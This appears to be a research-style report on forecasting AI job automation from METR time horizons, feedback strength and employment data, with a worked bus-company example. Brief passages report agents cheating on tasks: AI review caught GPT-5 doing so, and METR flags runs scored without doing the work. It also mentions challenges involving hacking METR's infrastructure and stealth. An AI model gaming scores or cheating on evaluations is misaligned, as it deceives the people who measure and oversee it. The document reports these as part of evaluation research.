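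Skill can make a task shorter or longer. One commenter on the coffee experiment, who gives technical support for industrial equipment, once told a customer to check that "the cables" were all properly connected. It took 20 minutes to discover that the network cable was missing. Naming the three cables might have cut the call to two minutes. A forecaster who counted the call as a 20-minute task would be including time lost to a misunderstanding. A skilled therapist, by contrast, may take longer because they let a silence run on.

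METR acknowledges that none of the tasks it uses to measure time horizons involve several exchanges with a person. Its results therefore can't settle whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace someone on a three-year project entirely on its own, or only with the usual feedback from a manager.

*OSWorld 2.0* tests a little of this, using simulated colleagues and users. In ten of its tasks, new messages can change what the agent should do. One agent was processing purchase orders when a chat message overrode an earlier rule, and a later correction changed the budget and the permitted suppliers. Agents tended to ignore such messages and carry on with the old plan. Six tasks, including at least one of those ten, require the agent to ask the user something. When a visa application lacked financial evidence, the weaker agents submitted the incomplete form without asking for the evidence.

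These failures didn't lower scores by much. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 earned partial scores of 45% and 46% on the tasks with changing messages, and 43% and 52% on the tasks that required a question, compared with about 49% across all tasks. With so few tasks, these differences could be chance. The simulated people only supply facts and instructions. They never get upset, lie or need persuading, so the tests cover the clerical part of dealing with colleagues but leave out most of what a negotiator or a therapist does.

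Employment data suggest that contact with people offers limited protection. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) compared US employment in the first halves of 2023 and 2026. They rated how much AI's growing abilities had raised each occupation's exposure. For each standard deviation of that rise, roughly the gap between office support and computer occupations, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%.

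Most of the decline came from office support, especially customer service, where staff deal with people all day. Technical occupations contributed little. Total employment in the more exposed occupations didn't clearly fall, and young people's unemployment there didn't rise, which suggests that employers hired fewer young people rather than laying more off. Dominski and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the decline. If it did, customer service was easier to automate than a count of its conversational skills would imply, perhaps because many calls are routine and the company already has the customer's records. The number of young workers held up in healthcare and service occupations, which also involve dealing with people but often require someone to be physically present.

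### Work that needs a human

Some work loses its value if no human does it, however well a machine performs. A client grieving a parent may want to talk to someone who has also lost one. Other work, such as signing a court judgment, requires a person with legal authority. Signing takes seconds, so a ranking by task length would place it among the first tasks for AI to take over, though it may well be the last.

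Dominski and colleagues try to allow for this. They split O\*NET's 19,281 tasks into about 99,000 subtasks and had three AI models rate each one. The models estimated how much time AI could save, judged whether AI could finish the subtask without a person, and judged whether people keep an advantage because the work requires physical presence, trust between people, institutional or legal authority, or tacit expert judgment. After averaging over a task's subtasks, the exposure score is

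E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

where A is the percentage of time AI could save, B the share of the work it could finish alone and C the share on which people keep an advantage. Preparing a tax return, for example, includes gathering documents, computing taxable income and authorising the return for submission. Suppose AI could save 80% of the time on some piece of work that only a licensed person may complete. A would be 80, B zero and C 100, for a score of 27. That is reasonable for exposure, since AI could speed up the work a great deal, but it would mislead anyone who read it as partial progress towards doing without the person.

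The human-advantage rating also mixes different kinds of obstacles. Physical presence and tacit judgment are obstacles partly because AI can't yet provide them, while authority depends on who the law allows to act. In the three models' ratings, people's advantage shrank most, on average, when chatbots arrived and again when reasoning models did. Better reasoning doesn't weaken a legal requirement, so the ratings probably reflect what AI can do more than who has to do the work. The ratings are also AI models' assessments of AI. The three models ranked occupations by exposure in a similar order but differed more on how exposed each one is.

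### Delay and exemption

Defenders of the horizon trend can reply that AI just started from a lower level at seeing, handling objects and talking with people. If its horizon for this work grows as fast as in software, the need for these skills will delay automation but not prevent it, as with the 40- to 100-fold gap in computer use.

The evidence on perception and physical work mostly supports this reply. Success on the household chores more than tripled in a year, and a general-purpose model beat a specialised policy on chores the policy couldn't manage. The main uncertainty is whether the gains will carry over from practised chores to homes and building sites the robot has never seen. Roofers, dishwashers and housekeepers are among the ten occupations whose exposure rose least between the years before chatbots and the arrival of AI agents, but it still rose by 9 to 12 points out of 100,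 compared with 65 for computer programmers.

For conversation, the reply is plausible but harder to test, because the other person sets the task's length and nobody can plot progress against it. A better measure would be success at an agreed outcome, such as resolving a complaint or teaching a pupil to add fractions.

The reply doesn't work for tasks that the law or the client requires a human to do. Laws and preferences change, and better AI may speed up those changes. But a growing time horizon doesn't determine when they change, and a forecast that treats a judge's signature as a ten-second task will be wrong about that task whatever doubling time it assumes.

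## Weak feedback and work that needs judgment

When a bookkeeper reconciles a shop's account with its bank statement, the two totals either match or they don't. If the owner then asks whether the business could support a second branch, the bookkeeper might spend 20 minutes on an answer, but nobody will know for a year or two whether it was good advice. By then, a rent increase or a new competitor may have made more difference than the advice did. The two tasks may take equally long, but only the first gives the bookkeeper a clear sign of success.

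Feedback is any sign, during or after the work, of whether it is being done well. It is weak when it is late, vague or absent. Feedback affects whether developers can train a model on the work, whether an agent can correct itself along the way, and whether the buyer can judge the result. The same work can have strong feedback for one of these purposes and weak feedback for another. For example, developers have plenty of translations to train on, but a client who can't read Japanese can't check a contract translated into Japanese. An audience knows at once whether a joke is funny, but no program can score jokes reliably.

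### Why training favours work that a program can score

Much of AI's recent progress comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. This takes a very large number of scores. A program can often test a piece of code in seconds, while the experts who compared AI work with professionals' work for GDPval spent more than an hour on each comparison. At that rate, one expert working full-time would need about 50 years to produce 100,000 scores.

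The marks also have to be accurate. Suppose a scorer gives the right verdict, pass or fail, with probability q. Good attempts then pass with probability q and bad ones with probability 1 − q, so their average scores differ by 2q − 1. The number of marked attempts it takes to detect that difference is roughly proportional to

q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

Training with a scorer who is right 60% of the time takes about 43 times as many attempts as training with one who is right 90% of the time. A model learns nothing from a scorer who is right half the time. Late feedback has a similar effect. If a model advises a business on opening a second branch, so much else happens before the branch succeeds or fails that the outcome is not much better than a coin flip for judging the advice.

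Progress has followed this pattern. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (October 2025), Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported that reinforcement learning had brought major advances, particularly where people can easily verify the answers. Since the start of 2025, the best scores had risen from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam and from about 10% to 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, largely without bigger training runs.

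Benchmark makers also want scores that are cheap, fast and hard to dispute, so they tend to choose the same kinds of task. Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that automatic scoring restricts the form of solutions, which tends to make tasks less open-ended and less dependent on value judgments. Naam calls this a selection bias. Models therefore get the most training on the kinds of work that benchmarks measure, and a rising score can overstate progress on other work.

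METR attaches this caveat to its own estimates. It reviewed internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and found that the company's index of model capabilities had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers easily verified tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model sped up their own work by as much as 12 times. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person working faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

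### Mistakes that nobody notices

Weak feedback also hurts an agent while it works, because the agent can't fix mistakes it doesn't notice. If losing its error messages cut a coding agent's time horizon to a tenth, its success rate on a task it used to complete 80% of the time would fall to 36%, assuming METR's typical success curve.

The buyer's problem is a matter of cost. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, an AI succeeds at it with probability p, and checking the result takes k hours. If a person redoes the work whenever the AI fails, the expected human time is k + (1 − p)T. That is less than T only if

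k < pT

If an AI succeeds at a two-hour task half the time, it saves time only if checking its work takes less than an hour. Checking a reconciliation takes a minute or so. Checking advice about a second branch means thinking the question through again, which may take as long as giving the advice. In that case the AI saves no time, however good it is.

The owner could stop checking and trust the AI, but then nobody catches its failures. If a bad result on a two-hour task takes the equivalent of 40 hours to fix later, skipping the check is better than doing the work by hand only when the AI succeeds more than 95% of the time (assuming the person never fails). Going from 50% to 95% takes about 4.9 doublings of the time horizon, or a year and a half at the current pace. Weak feedback therefore raises the success rate an employer needs, even when it doesn't lower the AI's success rate.

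This problem may get worse as AI improves. In The Transcript Desk's interview *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, METR's David Rein said that models' work gets harder to evaluate as they become more capable. Few people can check work that would have taken an expert weeks.

### Passing the tests and being accepted

Software work has some of the strongest feedback of any occupation, because a program can run the tests. But tests cover only part of what a reviewer looks for. In a study METR published in August 2025, an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but METR's staff read the code that passed and judged none of it ready to use as it stood. The problems included missing tests, thin documentation and code that would be hard to maintain.

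METR followed this with a larger comparison in 2026. Four people who maintain projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes and decided whether they would merge each one into the project. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the estimate of one half allows for this inconsistency. The agents could not respond to a reviewer's comments, as a human contributor would, so some of the rejected changes would probably have been accepted after a short conversation.

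If reviewers reject half of the work that passes the tests, an agent that passes on 60% of tasks would produce work worth merging on 30%. On METR's typical curve, this drop is equivalent to making every task about four times as long, and making up for it would take seven or eight months of progress at the current pace. For an agent that passes on 90% of tasks, the same halving is equivalent to making tasks 16 times as long. If reviewers kept rejecting half of the passing work as agents improved, the share worth merging could never exceed 50%, however long the time horizon became.

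The important question is therefore whether the rejection rate is falling, but METR's reviewers looked only at agents from 2024 and 2025. In Hong's test, current models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its staff. That test used a different kind of work, so it can't show whether the gap has narrowed. METR still lists the drop in performance under human review as one reason an eight-hour time horizon wouldn't mean that AI can automate all jobs.

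### METR's tests of judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Two of these tasks test judgment, and models were weaker on them than on coding.

In one test, models were asked to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers rated the designs. METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's account of an MIT Technology Review article. Designing evaluations is a fair sample of skilled research work. An evaluation can run without errors and still measure nothing interesting, and the designer doesn't find out until an experienced colleague reads the proposal.

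The same account describes the newest models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar" on these design tasks, and models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the verdict that models produced no useful designs. Perhaps METR's bar is lower than usefulness, or perhaps that harsher verdict covers mostly older models. Either way, the models improved over the year, but nobody can convert the improvement into doublings because the ratings are only ranked categories.

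In the other test, models were judges instead of authors, and they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. If models could mark arguments as well as people do, developers could use those marks as the missing feedback for training on this kind of work. Philosophy may be an extreme case, since philosophers disagree more about what makes a good argument than accountants do about what makes good accounts.

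METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a different set of tests. METR gave agents eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary. Yet they could complete tasks that would take people weeks on MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with Epoch AI. MirrorCode asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original source code. The work is long, but the goal is very clear because the new program has to behave like the old one.

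Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long criticized claims based on narrow benchmarks, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would need much more work.

### What OpenAI sees in its own research

OpenAI reported a similar gap two days before METR's update. Its models did worse on tasks employees gave them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. People disagree about what this means. The employees' tasks may be harder because they are open-ended, but they are also messier, depend more on context, and come from specialists who would do them faster than the people METR timed.

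The breakdown by kind of work helps a little. The table combines figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT, with figures from *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The last column is this report's own rough classification.

| Kind of work | Agents' success rate | Could a program check the result? |
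|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | Partly |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | Rarely |
| Communication | 69% | Hardly at all |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Infrastructure | 43% | Mostly |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% | Partly |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% | Mostly |

Communication has a higher success rate than the code, nearly the reverse of what we would expect if strong feedback were the main thing that made work easy for AI. Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question is usually quicker than building an environment. The staff's choice of which tasks to hand over may also explain some of it. The feedback itself may explain more, because somebody records a failure when code that serves models crashes or runs slowly, but a mediocre message to colleagues usually goes out anyway. Success rates are therefore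 probably too high for work with weak feedback, and for any survey in which judges only glance at the answers.

The company's researchers think the remaining human advantage is mostly in judgment. They rate themselves better than the models at choosing promising directions and at assessing the quality of code, data and scientific writing. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still decided which ideas and results to pursue.

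Staff who worked on the later stages of training and on safety said that people came up with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage, had developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them said that Codex had suggested important ones. Another was confident that their own judgment about which ideas deserve attention was better than the models', but not at all confident that this would last.

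### Whether the gap is growing

Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay, that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but their argument implies that forecasts based on verifiable tasks will become less accurate for open-ended work each year.

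*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, describes a direct test of open-ended research. The researchers used two AI papers that had not yet been published, so no model could have read the answers. They asked the papers' authors to write down the main research questions, then had agents try to answer them with thousands of dollars to spend on computing. The researchers concluded that agents can't yet do this kind of research. Two papers are a small sample, but the design is good because the agents had to decide for themselves which hypotheses to test and when to give one up.

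Forecasts for open-ended work depend on whether its time horizon is growing as fast as the horizon for verifiable work. If the horizon for open-ended work is a tenth as long and both double every 3.6 months, open-ended work stays about a year behind. If the horizon for open-ended work instead doubles every seven months, the ratio between the two horizons roughly triples each year, and the delay keeps growing.

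Tests judged by people don't show AI progress on open-ended work falling behind. On METR's typical curve, the rise in the best GDPval score up to February 2026 is equivalent to almost two doublings of the time horizon in well under a year. Scores on the Remote Labor Index also kept pace, though better agent software contributed to some of the gain.

But people can judge the work in these two tests, such as a 3D model of a pair of earbuds, in anything from a few minutes to about an hour. These results suggest that AI is keeping pace on work that no program can score but a person can judge quickly. They are weak evidence about research directions, business strategy or advice on opening a second branch, where even an expert reader may not know whether the work is good. If there is a growing gap, it is probably in that kind of work.

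### Models as graders

AI models could make weak feedback stronger by marking each other's work. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader that agreed with the human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent, the experts would be right about 82% of the time and the AI grader about 75%. By the formula above, training would then take a little over twice as many marked attempts with the AI grader as with experts, but the AI grader is so much faster and cheaper that this would matter little.

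The weak point is the assumption that the errors are independent. A human expert's mistakes differ from one report to the next, but an AI grader that gives higher marks to confident prose will do so every time, and a model trained on those marks will learn to write that way. Adding more marks doesn't correct an error they all share. AI graders can also be too lenient, as one was on the Remote Labor Index.

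Models seem more useful as graders when they are looking for something specific. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes how AI review of GPT-5's reasoning detected many cases of cheating. METR still uses language models in its time-horizon tests to flag runs where an agent may have got the score without doing the task, but several people check each flagged run before METR changes a result. Even work that a program can score needs some human judgment to confirm that the score is valid.

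### A second axis beside length

The strength of a task's feedback can't replace its length as a measure of difficulty. Some evidence does support ranking tasks by feedback, since agents finish weeks of work in MirrorCode but struggle to propose an evaluation that METR would want to run. But OpenAI's figures show that agents do badly at some of the most checkable work in the company. Within METR's suite, longer tasks are also clearly harder, even though a program scores all of them.

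It makes more sense to use task length and feedback strength together, partly because they overlap. Long work tends to be harder to check, and the designer of a nine-month leadership programme gets less feedback than someone adding up a restaurant bill. Some of the difficulty that forecasters attribute to length probably comes from weak feedback. Length also seems to predict difficulty less well for open-ended work, judging by the flat curve that Mertens and colleagues found. So a forecaster can rely on length with some confidence when feedback is strong, but should trust it less when feedback is weak.

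The main practical objection to using feedback is that it has no agreed unit, but one part of it, checking time, can be measured in hours. By the inequality above, an AI starts to save time on a task when its success rate exceeds the ratio of checking time to doing time. That ratio is about 7% for a reconciliation that takes 15 minutes to do and one minute to check, and 75% for a two-hour report that takes 90 minutes to check. Anyone who can estimate how long a task takes can also estimate this ratio, though it doesn't measure whether developers can train a model on the work or whether an agent can notice its own mistakes.

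METR's Matt Putz expects trends in AI performance on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, because the same things that make the work hard to check make improvement hard to measure. Forecasters have a doubling time for work with strong feedback, but they have to guess whether it applies to other work.

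## How a forecast changes when other features are added

The best defence of forecasting by task length is that messiness, missing context and AI's poor vision might only postpone automation. If these features only lower AI's chance of success, and the time horizon keeps doubling, AI will overcome each of them after a delay that a forecaster can calculate.

### Turning a gap into a delay

If the time horizon for some kind of work is R times shorter than for software, and both horizons double every D months, the shorter one needs log₂ R doublings to reach the point where software is today. So

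delay = D × log₂ R

Visual computer use had a horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings. At the 3.6 months per doubling that Kinniment and colleagues measured, that gap is a delay of 19 to 24 months. At seven months per doubling, roughly the average METR found for the years since 2019, it is 37 to 47 months. The delay is the same for a ten-minute task and a ten-hour one, so length would still rank tasks correctly within each kind of work.

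The same conversion works for anything that lowers the log-odds of success equally at every task length. On METR's typical success curve, lowering the log-odds by 0.6 halves the task length a model can handle at a given success rate, which sets the forecast back by one doubling.

| What the work involves | Doublings needed | Delay at 3.6 months | Delay at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating software by sight | 5.3 to 6.6 | 19 to 24 months | 37 to 47 months |
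| Insiders who work 5 to 18 times as fast as outsiders | 2.3 to 4.2 | 8 to 15 months | 16 to 29 months |
| A vaguely stated goal | 3.8 | 14 months | 27 months |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 2.3 | 8 months | 16 months |
| 98% success instead of 50% | 6.5 | 24 months | 46 months |

The figure for a vague goal comes from the drop in success in *AM-Bench*. The last row is there because Thomas Kwa of METR thinks that tasks where failures are costly and results are hard to check are worth automating only above 98% success. Requiring that success rate delays automation about as much as the gap between software and visual computer use.

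These delays add up. A task that requires operating software by sight, has a vague goal and needs 80% success is about 12 doublings behind a tidy software task that needs 50% success. Those doublings would take three and a half years at the faster pace and nearly seven at the slower one.

Computer use offers a rough test of the rule. OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a software horizon of 39 minutes, so the rule predicts that computer use would reach 39 minutes between July and December 2026. In *OSWorld 2.0*, published in June, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the computer tasks that were shorter than 45 minutes. At the current pace, models would need another seven or eight months, until early 2027, to complete half of them. The rule's prediction was therefore slightly too early, but *OSWorld 2.0* is also harder than the test METR used to measure the gap.

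### What the calculation assumes

A fixed delay requires that horizons grow equally fast in every kind of work. If the horizon doubles every D₁ months in software and every D₂ months in the lagging work, then the delay for a task of length T is

delay = D₂ × log₂ R + (D₂ − D₁) × log₂(T / h)

where h is today's software horizon. With a 50-fold gap, and doubling times of 3.6 and seven months, a task as long as the software horizon is 39 months behind instead of 20. Every further doubling of the task's length adds 3.4 months, so the longest tasks fall furthest behind.

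Measuring the same kind of work twice on the same tasks, some months apart, would show whether growth is equal, but few such measurements exist. METR had only one field with short horizons, visual computer use, and couldn't tell whether such fields usually catch up or stagnate. It also didn't know whether real tasks lag behind benchmarks by a constant factor or improve at a slower rate. The calculation works only if the lag is a constant factor.

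Naam argues for the slower rate. Naam accepts that a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings under exponential growth, but thinks the gap between benchmarks and work inside OpenAI is widening. Naam's estimate of OpenAI's 80% horizon already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools, so it is harder to blame the short horizon on bad requests, although the size of that allowance is uncertain. However, OpenAI's success rates on tasks of two to eight hours kept pace with METR's trend, which is evidence against the slower rate.

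The calculation also assumes that success falls with task length at the same rate everywhere. Raising the success rate at a given length from 50% to 80% takes 2.3 doublings of the time horizon with METR's slope, but about 15 with the slope Mertens and colleagues found for leading models. Measuring success rates at two or three lengths would show which slope applies.

METR considers the time horizon meaningless for a benchmark if, for more than half of the models, doubling a task's length raises the odds of failure by less than a factor of 1.28. In the survey by Mertens and colleagues, the factor is about 1.08. By that standard, work like the survey's has no meaningful time horizon, so this method cannot calculate a delay for it.

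Finally, the calculation assumes that no feature rules out success. A task that only a licensed person may perform is an obvious exception. Other exceptions are harder to recognise, because a task with a very low success rate can look impossible in a small sample. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If they had reviewed 20 designs, zero successes would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to 14%, which could rise as models improve. Better evidence that a feature rules out success would be a success rate that levels off below 100% on even the shortest tasks while models keep improving elsewhere.

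Even if all three assumptions hold, the delay stays constant only if the doubling time does. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, six doublings starting at 3.6 months take 17 months instead of 22. Forecasts are very sensitive to this speedup. METR's Kwa notes that in the AI Futures Project's model, changing one parameter for how quickly doublings speed up can move the forecast date of the first fully automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

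### Three tasks in one invented job

An analyst at a regional bus company has three regular tasks. A memo on the week's delays takes her 30 minutes, and an analysis of which routes lose money takes four hours. She also gets two-day projects, such as "sort out the night buses", without being told whether the manager wants lower costs, more passengers or fewer complaints.

All the numbers are illustrative. AI now succeeds at the four-hour analyses 50% of the time, and the company will hand over a task once AI succeeds 80% of the time. On METR's typical curve, with the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, the log-odds of success rise by about 2.0 a year. They rose by 0.41 a year in the survey by Mertens and colleagues.

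On the steep curve, a 16-hour project has a 23% chance of success today (log-odds of −1.19). Reaching 80% (log-odds of 1.39) requires a gain of 2.58 in log-odds, which takes about 16 months. The same calculation gives the other dates.

| Forecast | 30-minute memo | Four-hour analysis | Two-day project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length alone, steep slope | Now | 8 months | 16 months |
| Length alone, flat slope, same yearly gain | 7 months | 8 months | 9 months |
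| Length alone, flat slope, the survey's yearly gain | 32 months | 40 months | 46 months |
| Steep slope, lower level for the project | Now | 8 months | 29 months |

The slope determines how far apart the dates are, and the yearly gain determines how soon they arrive. With the steep slope, the company hands over the work in stages over 16 months. With the flat slope and the same yearly gain, it hands over nothing for half a year and then all three tasks within three months. With the survey's slower gain, it hands over nothing for more than two and a half years.

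The last row adds the unstated goal, using the drop in success for vague goals in *AM-Bench*. The project's chance of success today falls to 3%, and the forecast date moves 14 months later. A manager who spent an hour writing down what the project is for would therefore improve its chance of success as much as 14 months of AI progress would. Writing this down is a new task for a person, and a forecast based on project length would leave it out.

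In this example, the task with the vaguest goal is also the longest, so accounting for vagueness changes the forecast dates but not their order. If the memo had the vague goal instead, AI would reach 80% on it after about 11 months, three months later than on an analysis that takes eight times as long. A vague goal could also keep AI from ever reaching 80%. If the manager has no settled aim for three projects in ten and rejects all the work on them, AI's success rate can't exceed 70%.

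The company could find out now which slope applies by trying AI on some of its memos. AI should already write 86% of them well enough if the slope is steep, compared with 57% if it is flat. In a trial of 40 memos, the company would expect about 34 successes with the steep slope and 23 with the flat one, a larger difference than chance would usually produce.

### Other measures a forecaster could use

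Most forecasts of AI and work don't use task length. Many instead rate occupations, following Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used language models to classify how exposed each O\*NET task is to AI.

| Measure | What it predicts | What data it needs | What it has been checked against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length | When AI will complete tasks of a given length | Task lengths and AI's results on test tasks | AI's success, mostly in software |
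| Exposure ratings | Which occupations AI could affect most, without dates | Task descriptions and ratings | How many workers say they use AI |
| Ratings by stage of AI capability | How much exposure rises with each generation of AI | The same, plus a description of each generation | Workers' reported use and US employment |
| General capability index | How able each new model is overall | Scores on many benchmarks | METR's horizons |
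| Length and other features together | The chance that a given AI completes a given task | Repeated attempts at tasks with known lengths and features | Software tasks left out of the fitting |

Dominski and colleagues compared exposure ratings with a survey that asked workers in 141 occupations whether they used generative AI at work. The ratings by Eloundou and colleagues had a correlation of 0.73 with reported use, so they account for about half of the variation in use between occupations. That is a good result for a measure that needs only task descriptions. But a worker who uses AI for a first draft counts as a user, so the survey doesn't measure whether AI could do the task alone.

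Dominski and colleagues rated the same tasks for four stages of AI: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. Average exposure across occupations rose from 12 points out of 100 to 27, 36 and then 45. The rise across all four stages had a correlation of 0.71 with reported use, so rating by stage didn't improve on the older measure. It does date each change, which allows a comparison with employment. But extending the ratings into the future requires a description of what the next generation of AI will be able to do, which is what a forecaster is trying to find out.

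A general index avoids this problem because it can be extrapolated like a time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks, but Fithian notes that this leaves it without a unit that has meaning outside the index. Forecasters get around this by converting index points into time horizons. According to Naam, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has tested. A gain of 15 points would then mean a horizon eight times as long, whether the work is done by a programmer, a lawyer or a bus company's analyst. The converted figures also far exceeded the 80% horizons that Naam calculated for OpenAI's and Google's own work.

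The most promising approach is to predict success from length and other features together. Nguyen and Fithian's model, which lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, does part of this and predicted results on unseen software tasks better than length alone. A version for office work could add a term for each feature:

log-odds of success = ability − β × f(length) − w₁ × (vague goal) − w₂ × (missing context) − w₃ × (weak feedback)

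A forecaster would estimate the weights w from results, whereas METR's messiness score gives every feature one point. Nobody has yet fitted such a model across occupations.

The survey by Mertens and colleagues suggests how much adding occupation could improve a forecast based on task length. AI's answers were good enough 49.8% of the time in legal work and 69.0% in installation and repair, where the survey covered only tasks that involve text. Legal tasks took about twice as long on average, but that explains only a tenth of the gap, based on the survey's curve relating success to task length. The rest of the gap equals about 21 months of AI progress at the survey's pace, and is larger than the effect of making a task 100 times longer. Between computer work (55.6%) and office support (63.9%), however, length explains over half of the gap. Length therefore explains much more of the gap between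 some occupations than between others, and a model with both length and occupation would show which.

Lack of data makes it hard to add features to a forecast. Estimating an 80% success rate with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way takes roughly 50 tasks. A company that wanted this for three task lengths, with and without a clear goal, would need 300 tasks, more than METR's whole suite of 228. Higher standards require far more tasks, and METR's Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

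None of these measures has a record of predicting which jobs AI would take over. Exposure ratings have the best evidence of a link to what happens in workplaces, and task length has the best evidence of a link to whether AI succeeds. A sensible forecaster would use exposure ratings to choose which occupations to study, then test AI on a sample of their tasks at several lengths. The general index is mainly useful for judging how fast AI's results are likely to improve.

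### From tasks to jobs

Researchers usually forecast how AI will affect a job by averaging the forecasts for its tasks. Eloundou and colleagues gave full weight to tasks that O\*NET lists as core to an occupation and half weight to the others. By that method, AI could help with 44% of a massage therapist's tasks, such as keeping treatment records and writing treatment plans. In *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (2026), Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues estimate that those tasks take up only 16% of a therapist's working time.

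They calculated this from how often workers do each task, which O\*NET records, and how long one instance takes, which it doesn't. A language model judged which of two tasks takes longer, for many pairs of tasks. The researchers then looked for lengths that fit these rankings and also fill a normal working day:

sum over all tasks of (times per day × hours per instance) = hours in a working day

This gives forecasters the task lengths that O\*NET lacks, for nearly 18,000 tasks. The lengths depend on a language model's rankings, although the researchers also collected data from workers in several occupations as a check. Weighting by time changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and shifted the top of the list from clerical to analytical work.

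In a 160-hour month, the bus company's analyst writes 48 memos, does ten analyses and completes six projects, which take up 15%, 25% and 60% of her time. If AI follows the steep curve and the projects have a vague goal, AI can do the memos and analyses within a year. Those are two of her three types of task and 91% of the items she finishes, but only 40% of her hours.

AI can't replace the analyst until it can do her projects, which are her hardest task, so the date for the whole job is the latest in the row, 29 months, not the average. METR likewise expects the timing of automation in AI research and the wider economy to depend on progress in the last skills to be automated. With many tasks, the last one can come very late. O\*NET lists about 21 tasks per occupation. If each had an independent 90% chance of being automatable by some date, AI could do all of them in only 11% of occupations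 by then. The true share would be higher because the chances aren't independent, since one better model improves many tasks at once.

However, employers can benefit from AI before it can do every task in a job. If a company wants no more work than before, six analysts can do what ten did once AI has taken over 40% of the hours, ignoring the time spent checking. If it wants more projects, ten analysts can complete 100 a month instead of 60. At OpenAI, people remain central to research, and agents succeed only 35% of the time at launching training runs. Yet when the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but the answer suggests that AI can change how many people a team needs long before it can do anyone's whole job.

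David Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), cited by Mertens and colleagues, argue that automation can raise or lower the remaining workers' wages, depending on how much expertise the automated tasks need. If AI takes over the analyst's memos, the remaining job is harder on average. Fewer people are qualified for it, so pay may rise even if the company hires fewer analysts. If AI takes over the route analyses and leaves the memos, people with less training can do more of the job, so pay may fall even if the company hires just as many analysts.

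Forecasts that differ only in their measure of difficulty can therefore point to opposite effects on wages. If tasks are ranked by length, the memos are automated first. If they are ranked by feedback, the route analyses might be automated first, because someone can check them against the accounts, while a manager has to judge whether a memo is any good. Task length doesn't determine the effect on wages, since a short task can need more expertise than a long one.

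The changes since 2023 fit a pattern in which AI takes over the work that beginners do. Dominski and colleagues found that the fall in young workers in the more exposed occupations was mainly among those without a college degree, while college graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time positions there. Some economists expect this pattern because AI can do many of the tasks that teach less experienced workers the job. At the bus company, a trainee might spend two years on memos before getting a project. If AI writes the memos, the company saves the trainee's wages now, but later it may have nobody who knows enough about the buses for the projects AI still can't do.
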